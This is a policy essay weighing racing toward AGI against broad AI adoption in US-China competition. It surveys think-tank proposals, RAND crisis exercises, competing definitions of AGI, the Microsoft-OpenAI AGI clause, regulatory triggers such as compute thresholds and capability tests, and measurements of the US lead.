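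CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) followed nine days later and praised the AI Action Plan for leaving out the term AGI. It calls AGI an "arbitrary term" that may matter to the industry but shouldn't guide national policy. It is also more cautious about adoption than most of this camp. It objects that talk of imminent AGI has pressured teachers to bring AI into classrooms quickly, which gets the AI labs more users, data and revenue. It calls for "thoughtful, deliberate, and evidence-based" adoption, and a country that followed this advice might use less AI at first.

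Ding belongs mostly with this group. He expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy, so AGI arriving a few years earlier or later wouldn't change his advice much. An AGI that overcame the obstacles to its own adoption would be an exception, because his theory depends on slow adoption.

### How much better would the models have to be?

A simple formula shows what each camp is betting on:

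**gain = share of work affected × adoption × saving per task**

The share of work affected is the part of working time spent on tasks AI could help with. Adoption is the fraction of that work for which people use AI, and the saving is how much time they save when they do. The numbers below are invented. Country A has better models, which can help with more tasks and save more time on each, but Country B uses its models much more.

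| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 50% | 40% |
| Adoption | 30% | 70% |
| Saving per task | 40% | 30% |
| **Gain (working time saved)** | **6%** | **8.4%** |

Country B gains more, although its models are worse in both respects. At full adoption, Country A's models would save 20% of working time and Country B's would save 12%, so Country A's are about 1.7 times as good. To match Country B's gain, Country A's models would have to be 2.3 times as good, because adoption in Country B is 2.3 times as high (70 divided by 30). If Country A's models still helped with half of all work, they would have to save 56% of the time on each task instead of 40%.

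That is a big improvement for an office tool, but a small one for AGI. Suppose Country A builds a system that can help with 90% of work and save 80% of the time that work takes. At 30% adoption, Country A now gains 21.6%, while Country B would gain only 12% even if everyone there used its old models for everything those models could do. Even at 12% adoption, Country A would stay ahead of Country B's actual gain of 8.4%. The application-focused camp can't win the argument on adoption rates alone if only one country has AGI.

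Country B can come out ahead if it gets AGI too. With the same system and 70% adoption, it would gain about 50%, more than twice as much as Country A. The result then depends on whether Country B can copy the system faster than Country A can teach its firms to use it. Ding's history suggests that Country B can, but people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think Country A won't give it enough time.

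Adoption also causes losses that the formula leaves out. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes that countries compete for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Country B's original lead was 2.4 percentage points, so it would fall behind Country A if hasty adoption made it lose an extra 3% of its working time to mistakes and repairs. A bad accident could also reduce adoption, since people avoid tools they don't trust. For this reason, the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) makes public trust a condition of deploying AI at scale.

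The formula also assumes that a country benefits in proportion to how many people use AI. That is reasonable for paperwork, but much less so for weapons or codebreaking. A hospital system gets little from AI until thousands of nurses and clerks use it. If AI could break a rival's codes, however, an intelligence agency would need only a few people who knew how to use it. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed for the Harvard Gazette in *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), expects being first to matter only in some areas, and weapons and codebreaking are plausible candidates.

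## The case for a strategy that works whether or not AGI arrives

An official who takes either camp's advice is relying on a forecast. If she builds the computing cluster, she is betting that AGI will come soon. She may have prepared for the wrong contest if she spends the money on training and software instead and a rival reaches AGI first. A third group of writers, several of them former officials, thinks she should look for policies that would do reasonably well either way.

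CNAS (2024) made an early version of this case that December. It warned that the Biden administration was beginning to base most of its AI strategy on uncertain projections about frontier models. It cited the October 2024 memorandum as evidence, although Jake Sullivan describes the same document as mostly about slow adoption. CNAS advised the incoming Trump team to support frontier models and other uses of AI "in equal measure".

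### Eight worlds

Sullivan later worked out the most systematic version himself. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that the website Kritik Bakis reposted, he and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the government, argue that every confident AI policy depends on hidden answers to three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate to superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stops for a while and remains uneven across tasks?
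- Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough, for example by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on applications and planning to copy?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight combinations.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
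|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Mobilize to get there first |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead and reassure other countries |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses, or hold back |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and prosperity |
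| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Put exports at the center of foreign policy |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the world's default |

World One is close to the future Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. The government might need a second Manhattan Project, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad power over industry for national defense. It would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner. It would tighten chip controls as far as it could enforce them. Sullivan and Feldman also think Washington would have good reason to seek an agreement with Beijing to slow down, since neither would want to lose control of a superintelligence, but they expect any agreement to be fragile.

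In World Three, superintelligence is just as powerful but rivals can copy it. A single national project would add little security, because China would soon have whatever it built. Washington would keep spending on frontier AI, since even a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous, but it would put much more effort into protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health. Chip controls would be nearly useless if copying was easy because China had good chips of its own, but they could still slow China down if it relied on theft and distillation.

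World Seven has no superintelligence, and the United States and China compete mainly to get their systems into use. The US government would help pay for data centers and networks in poorer countries, partly through the Development Finance Corporation, its overseas investment agency. It might also let anyone download safe versions of American models, so foreign companies build on those instead of Chinese ones. In World One, by contrast, publishing a frontier model could give away the whole American advantage.

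Washington would have the easiest time in World Six. With a comfortable lead, it could concentrate on new medicines, education and struggling industries, and export only systems it considered safe.

Only World One clearly calls for a Manhattan Project, but that doesn't mean the chance of needing one is 1 in 8, because the worlds aren't equally likely and one can turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two might not last long.

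The two list some priorities that hold in most of the worlds: chips, data centers and energy, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people from home and abroad, risk management, and cooperation with allies. They also include "diffusion", by which they mean exports. They call for aggressive adoption by American industry and the military in World Five, but Jeffrey Ding would put adoption at home much higher on the list.

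They recommend that an official pick the world she thinks most likely, rather than split resources evenly among the possibilities. She should test each policy against that world, then hedge against the worst of the others, preferring policies she can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing, such as faster copying or a jump in Chinese investment.

Chip controls show how hard it can be to judge what is reversible. The government can lift a restriction next year, but it can't recall chips that companies have already sold, so the controls look like a good hedge. That conclusion favors a policy Sullivan helped design. But if the controls push Chinese customers to Huawei and Huawei catches up, lifting the controls won't undo that.

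### Five races and six strategies

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, and Jim Mitre of RAND think several contests are going on at the same time. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five:

- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI. They think the United States has a narrow lead, and they want strict export controls, better security at laboratories, and enough power, data and talent for the companies.
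- **National security.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies have to turn new models into an advantage. American agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to the latest models.
- **The economy.** China is ahead in industrial robots, so they propose tax credits and grants for AI in manufacturing, logistics and energy, along with retraining for workers who lose their jobs.
- **The global "tech stack".** China offers cheap, adequate systems to developing countries that American investors neglect. Kahl and Mitre want government-backed finance to compete there.
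- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries are tempted to cut corners on safety. Here the aim is to avoid racing, by rehearsing for disasters and cooperating narrowly with China, perhaps by sharing information about AI accidents.

They consider the American position in the other four races much weaker than in the race to AGI. Their argument doesn't depend on predicting whether AGI will arrive, because all five races have already started. However, it gives an official no way to choose which race to fund if she can't afford them all.

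Kahl developed the point in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. According to its subtitle, neither country "Can Achieve True Tech Dominance". He expects an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to QOSHE's copy of the essay (2026). But the two countries' best models already differed only marginally on everyday jobs such as translation or routine code. Kahl worried that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would deepen the split, with American companies ahead in advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap exports and in AI for factories and machines.

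If he is right, the United States needs to prepare for a long competition without a winner and work with China on shared dangers. But his forecast fits a world without superintelligence better than one with it, so it is less neutral between the two camps than the five races are.

Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi of RAND think Washington has a plan for AI technology but no national strategy for what AI will do to the country. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six "archetypal" strategies, meaning simplified ones that each pursue a single main goal. Pascal, in *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote, gives the goals and the main risks:

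- Stay ahead in frontier models and chips. Freely available models could undercut the lead.
- Spread AI through the domestic economy. Job losses, cautious bureaucracies or safety failures could slow adoption.
- Become the hub of the world's AI infrastructure. Other countries might resent the dependence or prefer subsidized Chinese systems.
- Make AI safe at home, through licensing and an ability to respond quickly to accidents. Innovation might slow while other countries ignored the rules.
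- Make sure that ordinary Americans benefit. Inequality and distrust could get in the way.
- Share the benefits with the rest of the world. The budget may be too small.

An official who knew for certain which of the eight worlds she was in would still have to choose among these strategies, because they are based on different views of what the country wants from AI.

Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking whatever happens. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) held a meeting on the same idea with two members of Congress and a group of experts. Participants broadly agreed that the dangers increase as systems become more capable and autonomous, and don't depend on a single milestone. Preparation can therefore start before people agree on what AGI is.

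Much of this preparation is about resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping its later options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. Jackson, in a RAND paper on the AI "pentathlon", adds that companies, cities and states can do a lot of this preparation themselves, as they did for terrorism after September 11.

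### The "Day After AGI" exercises

Crises often force presidents to abandon their plans. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends in advance but mostly failed to plan for the worst results. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let people practice responding to an AI crisis of this kind.

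*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which 10 to 16 people, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours with no preparation. In the security scenarios, a facilitator playing the national security adviser runs the meeting. The players respond to a crisis and then to a new development in it, making a recommendation each time.

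According to Girven, who works on the project, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by late 2025, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten sessions about an AI-designed virus. The 119 players included senior government officials. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations.

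The scenario most relevant to the argument over racing is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Their other recommendations depended on their assumptions. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.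 Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Players on all sides needed to know whether the technical claims were true, including whether the American company had built what it said it had and whether China could really do it in 12 months. The government would need experts who could check such claims quickly, and it could hire them now without deciding who is right about AGI.

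The exercises can't show how likely these events are, because RAND writes the crisis. They also can't show whether a recommendation would work, because the game ends before the results are known. Six sessions with invited players are also weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Smith and colleagues are waiting to judge which policies are best until they have enough runs to compare. For now, the exercises are better at finding gaps, such as missing plans and expertise.

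Games have also revealed gaps on the application side. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing safety nets could cope. A country that spread such systems quickly would face this problem sooner.

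### When the best choice changes

The decision table below shows how much the choice of strategy depends on the odds that the world is "AGI-decisive", meaning that AGI arrives and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. AGI-decisive worlds correspond roughly to Worlds One and Two. The payoffs are invented scores for how well the United States does.

| Policy | AGI-decisive world | Any other world |
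|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 100 | 20 |
| Diffusion-first | 30 | 60 |
| Mixed | 70 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability of an AGI-decisive world, the expected scores are:

- **Frontier-first:** 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*
- **Diffusion-first:** 30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 30*p*
- **Mixed:** 70*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 20*p*

Diffusion-first and the mixed policy score the same when 60 − 30*p* = 50 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 20%. The mixed policy and frontier-first score the same when 50 + 20*p* = 20 + 80*p*, which gives *p* = 50%. So diffusion-first is best when *p* is below 20%, frontier-first is best when it is above 50%, and the mixed policy is best in between, although the mixed policy is never the best choice once it is known whether AGI has arrived.

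A person can think AGI is quite likely and still have a low *p*. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 40% chance of being hard for rivals to copy if it does, has a *p* of only 20%. By these numbers, she should be undecided between the mixed policy and putting diffusion first.

People who fear permanent defeat will say that 30 is far too high a score for losing the race to AGI. If the score is −300 instead, diffusion-first stops being the best choice once *p* passes about 3%, but the mixed policy still beats frontier-first until *p* reaches 50%. The fear of defeat therefore justifies serious work at the frontier, but not putting that work ahead of everything else.

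That holds only if the mixed policy keeps the country close enough to the front. If the mixed policy would lose the race too, it also scores −300 in the AGI-decisive world, and frontier-first becomes the best choice once *p* passes about 9%. So the two camps may disagree less about the odds of AGI than about whether second place, or a small lead, would be good enough.

The table also treats the odds as fixed, but an American sprint might persuade China to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model each country's moves as responses to the other's.

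### Are there enough chips, power and officials?

Hedging could leave the country with two half-built programs. A chip can't train a frontier model and process benefit claims at the same time, a new power line can supply only so many data centers, and senior officials have limited time. If dividing these resources cut the mixed policy's scores from 70 and 50 to 60 and 35, that policy would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. An official would do better to choose one of the other two policies, switching from diffusion-first to frontier-first at a *p* of about 36%. A mixed policy is worth having only if it does better than the average of the two policies it combines.

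A strategy that supports both frontier development and adoption may well do better, because the two programs can share data centers, electricity and skilled people. Private money is also already concentrated on the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman say that many leading American laboratories are putting their resources into huge training runs rather than safe deployment or broad adoption. If so, public money for adoption would balance the country's overall investment without depriving frontier work of the resources it needs. Much of what the government can do for the frontier, such as issuing permits faster, requires no chips.

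Officials' time is harder to spread across several plans. Sullivan and Feldman want a "ready-to-execute plan" for each of the eight worlds, but the government lacks expertise and decides slowly, according to Pascal's summary of Mazarr and Agachi. The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, which has no staff of its own, is an example of an under-resourced hedge. It would make more sense to prepare thoroughly for the most likely world and keep the other plans short, with a few technical experts watching for signs that the odds have changed.

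Some decisions can't be split. The government can fund both a cluster and a training program, but it can't have a company both lock up a model's weights and publish them. An official who is unsure which world she is in has a reason to wait, because she can allow publication later but can't take back weights already on thousands of computers. But in World Seven, foreign companies would be building on Chinese models while she waited.

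## Whether AGI can be defined well enough for law and policy

An official can prepare for several possible futures without deciding exactly what AGI is. A law that binds companies has to be more precise, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to the model it is building. US policymakers have mostly avoided writing a precise definition so far. Congress left AGI undefined in the 2025 defense law, and the "Super Intelligence" order uses an existing definition that covers nearly all AI.

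Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares his definition with eight others.

### What the definitions measure

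Many definitions of AGI require AI to match people across a wide range of tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized this meaning in the early 2000s, describing a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. This description doesn't specify which tasks or which people, so it's unclear whether AGI would have to be able to draft a merger agreement, which a typical corporate lawyer can do but a typical adult can't.

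OpenAI's charter refers instead to "economically valuable work". Money is easier to measure than intelligence, but the value of a task falls once machines can do it cheaply, and people move on to other work. Self-driving farm machinery could now do much of the work most Americans did in 1800, but nobody calls it AGI. It also matters whether businesses have to be using the AI or it only has to be capable of the work. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires adoption.

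Other definitions require autonomy, meaning that the AI can set and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the methods. This comes closest to what people fear about losing control of AI. But a company could easily evade a legal test based on autonomy by adding a step in which an employee clicks "approve". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because the owner of a very capable system can still choose to use it only as a consultant.

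The newest approach borrows the tests that psychologists give to people, and it produces a score.

### "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with five levels. A system's level depends on how well it does most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above Level 1, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they wouldn't compare its English writing with that of people who can't read English.

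| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 as of September 2023. It suggests that Level 2 is closest to what most people have meant by AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Level 4 better. A system qualifies for a level as soon as it can do the required tasks, even if nobody deploys it.

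A law could attach stricter duties to each higher level, but a regulator couldn't yet tell which level a model had reached. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they say it will probably be very high but below 100%. Google researchers returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

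### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results.

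Each of the map's ten abilities is worth 10 points and is divided into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Testers give the model tasks for every part and add up the points. A score of 100 means the model is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
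| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures mental abilities, not economic value, and doesn't directly predict automation. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore does not mean that the model could do 57% of jobs.

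Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in everything else but no ability to store new memories would score 90, although a person in that condition would struggle to hold most jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the ten scores in ways that penalize such gaps more heavily. One method multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scores 57 when the points are added, but it would score 0 by this method because it got zero for memory storage. A legislature that wanted to use the test would have to choose how to combine the scores.

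The method does have one big advantage for a regulator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a company can't quietly drop the abilities its model fails, because all ten come from an existing theory. The paper also finds it unclear whether a model can qualify by doing the tasks when prompted.

GPT-5 is AGI by one published definition but fell 43 points short by another, which gives AI systems a score. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, do many kinds of tasks, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. GPT-5 can do all of that better, so it also qualifies under their definition.

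GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, but nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The newer models also qualify under the 2023 definition and would presumably score well above 57. To reach 100, they would need full marks for long-term memory as well as mathematics.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think a better definition would solve the problem. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and its use soon helped end a war. An announcement of AGI would have no such immediate effect, because businesses would still have to adopt the technology. The managers of a Manhattan Project for AGI wouldn't know when they had finished or how much more to spend.

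They also find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. If the definition depends on AI's effects, nobody can test for AGI in a laboratory. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. If the definition depends on humanlike understanding, nobody can observe that directly. If it depends on test scores, companies will build models that do well on the tests but may not be useful. Companies also have strong financial reasons to announce that they have reached AGI, whatever the definition.

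But governments often plan around changes that have no clear starting point. In December 2008 a committee of economists announced that the United States had been in a recession for a year. No obvious event had marked its start, but the recession was real and it made sense to have prepared for one. The law uses a more precise test for extended unemployment benefits, which start when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, whether or not anyone has declared a recession.

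The term "AGI" could be useful in the same limited way. The Pentagon's steering committee doesn't need an exact threshold to study how war might change as AI approaches human ability, but a ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders and Casar proposed, would need one.

This reply works only if "AGI" refers to a real change, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They expect the economic effects to take decades, but they concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and want early warning of it. They also say their essay doesn't analyze military AI. Since codebreaking may not depend on wide adoption, their argument is much stronger for economic policy than for national security.

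The lack of an agreed definition can affect the advice a president gets. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" games, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, and Predd and colleagues found that this in turn depended on how each player defined AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite the games as evidence that definitions matter for policy and say the recommendations "varied dramatically". The games were not a controlled experiment, so some of the variation may have come from players' other beliefs about China or the technology.

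Two players could agree on every fact about the new model and still give the president opposite advice because they define AGI differently. A player who takes AGI to mean a high score on mental tests may expect years of gradual adoption to follow, while one who takes it to mean AI that can do AI research may think the government has only a few months.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's public definition of AGI, in its charter, gives a court little guidance.

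The companies later agreed on a more concrete definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could at least estimate that, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A company might make $100 billion from a very popular chatbot, or lose money on a system as capable as any scientist.

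OpenAI and Microsoft also had to settle who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been able to declare AGI alone, although it stood to gain from doing so. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if they reached AGI.

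That reduced the stakes, but other terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI was reached, and OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. The companies hadn't specified the panel's members, its criteria or even a definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said their contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI condition on the payments. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would share revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

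The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that revenue sharing no longer depends on AGI. The AGI condition on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods could have survived, since the announcement doesn't mention those rights. Under the October agreement, they ended when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

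Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried to define AGI with a profit test and then an expert panel, but ended up relying mostly on dates. This suggests that AGI would be hard to define in a statute. The companies could use dates because they were dividing up money. A safety law can't rely on a fixed date such as 2030, because dangerous models may arrive earlier or later.

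### What a law could measure instead

A law could name dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Sarma and colleagues note that such capabilities may appear before AGI, however it is defined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a debate over whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities.

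This approach ties the rule directly to the harm, but legislators have to anticipate the harm. A regulator would need to add to the list as models gained new abilities. It would also have to run expensive tests, and a test that fails to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Training compute is easier to check, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even the 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used compute limits, which applied if Microsoft tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached.

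Compute is only a rough guide to ability, though. Companies can keep a model's training compute just below a reporting threshold, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that algorithms become a little over three times as efficient each year, a company could build an equally capable model three years later with about a thirtieth of the compute. The new model could then fall far below the threshold even if the original had to be reported.

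The share of AI research done by AI is the best early sign of recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than 50% of the research. Suppose the share means the fraction of researchers' former working time that AI has taken over, and that AI does its part almost instantly. At 50%, the remaining work takes half the original time, so research goes twice as fast. At 90%, it goes ten times as fast, the pace Aschenbrenner expects. A 50% trigger would therefore give some warning, unless the share rose to 90% very quickly.

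The share of a company's research done by AI would be hard to measure reliably. If programming was 40% of researchers' work and AI now does 90% of it, AI has taken over 36% of the research. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could count the hours differently to report a lower share, and outsiders would have trouble checking. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures unless their competitors do too, and suggest common measurement standards.

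A regulator could combine the three measures. It could use compute to decide which companies have to submit models for testing, as long as it lowered the threshold when algorithms improved. It could then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs, and the research share to decide how often to repeat the tests. Yearly tests may be enough for a company that takes a year to build its next model, but not for one whose AI can build the next model in a month.

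## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting national power

A country could reach AGI first and gain little from it. Its rivals might catch up within months, or it might stay ahead for years without the lead helping it win wars, sell more abroad or get its way in negotiations. The case for racing depends on the lead lasting and on the leader being able to use it.

### How far ahead American models are

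Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many tests, and it measures the gaps between them in months. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a similar comparison of models' hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tried to break into simulated company networks.

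| Models compared | Measured by | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese, general ability | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Closed and open-weight, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Closed and open-weight, hacking | AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Closed and open-weight, hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

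Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the gap between closed and open-weight models is largely a gap between American and Chinese companies.

Stanford's annual AI Index makes the lead look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Both kinds of measurement can be right, because if scores rise by 5% a year, a rival that is 2.7% behind needs about six and a half months to reach today's best score.

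The measured gap also depends on who picks the tests. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35. Those results would put K3 roughly level with one leading American model and behind another, but companies tend to publish the tests that suit them.

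These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. This omission matters much more for judging a race to AGI than for judging office software, because self-improvement would happen inside the laboratory first.

### How a follower catches up

A follower in AI can catch up by repeating the leader's research, which is easier the second time because the follower knows the result is possible and often has a published paper to work from. It can also hire people who did the original work, download an open-weight model and improve it, train its own model on a better one's answers (distillation), or steal the weights. It still needs chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee that China was working on everything from chips to applications.

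The follower's product can be much cheaper, too. AISI estimated that one long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the simulated network, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Recursive self-improvement would close some of these routes. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals no answers to train on. Former employees would be less useful to a rival if AI had made the important discoveries and they only partly understood them. Stealing a model's weights would become more rewarding, since they would include everything the AI had learned to do. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the AI to do research.

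*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model, built at RAND, of when a lead in AI fades and when it grows. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, how widely they use AI and how much hardware they have. Imitation tends to shrink these gaps. But a lead can also widen them, because better AI gets used more, wider use teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more chips. Sytsma gave one economy a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen settings.

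The follower caught up in only 20% to 24% of the runs, and the length of the head start made little difference. It had more effect on how far behind the follower ended up in the other runs. Where investment adjusted quickly, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of these extreme cases.

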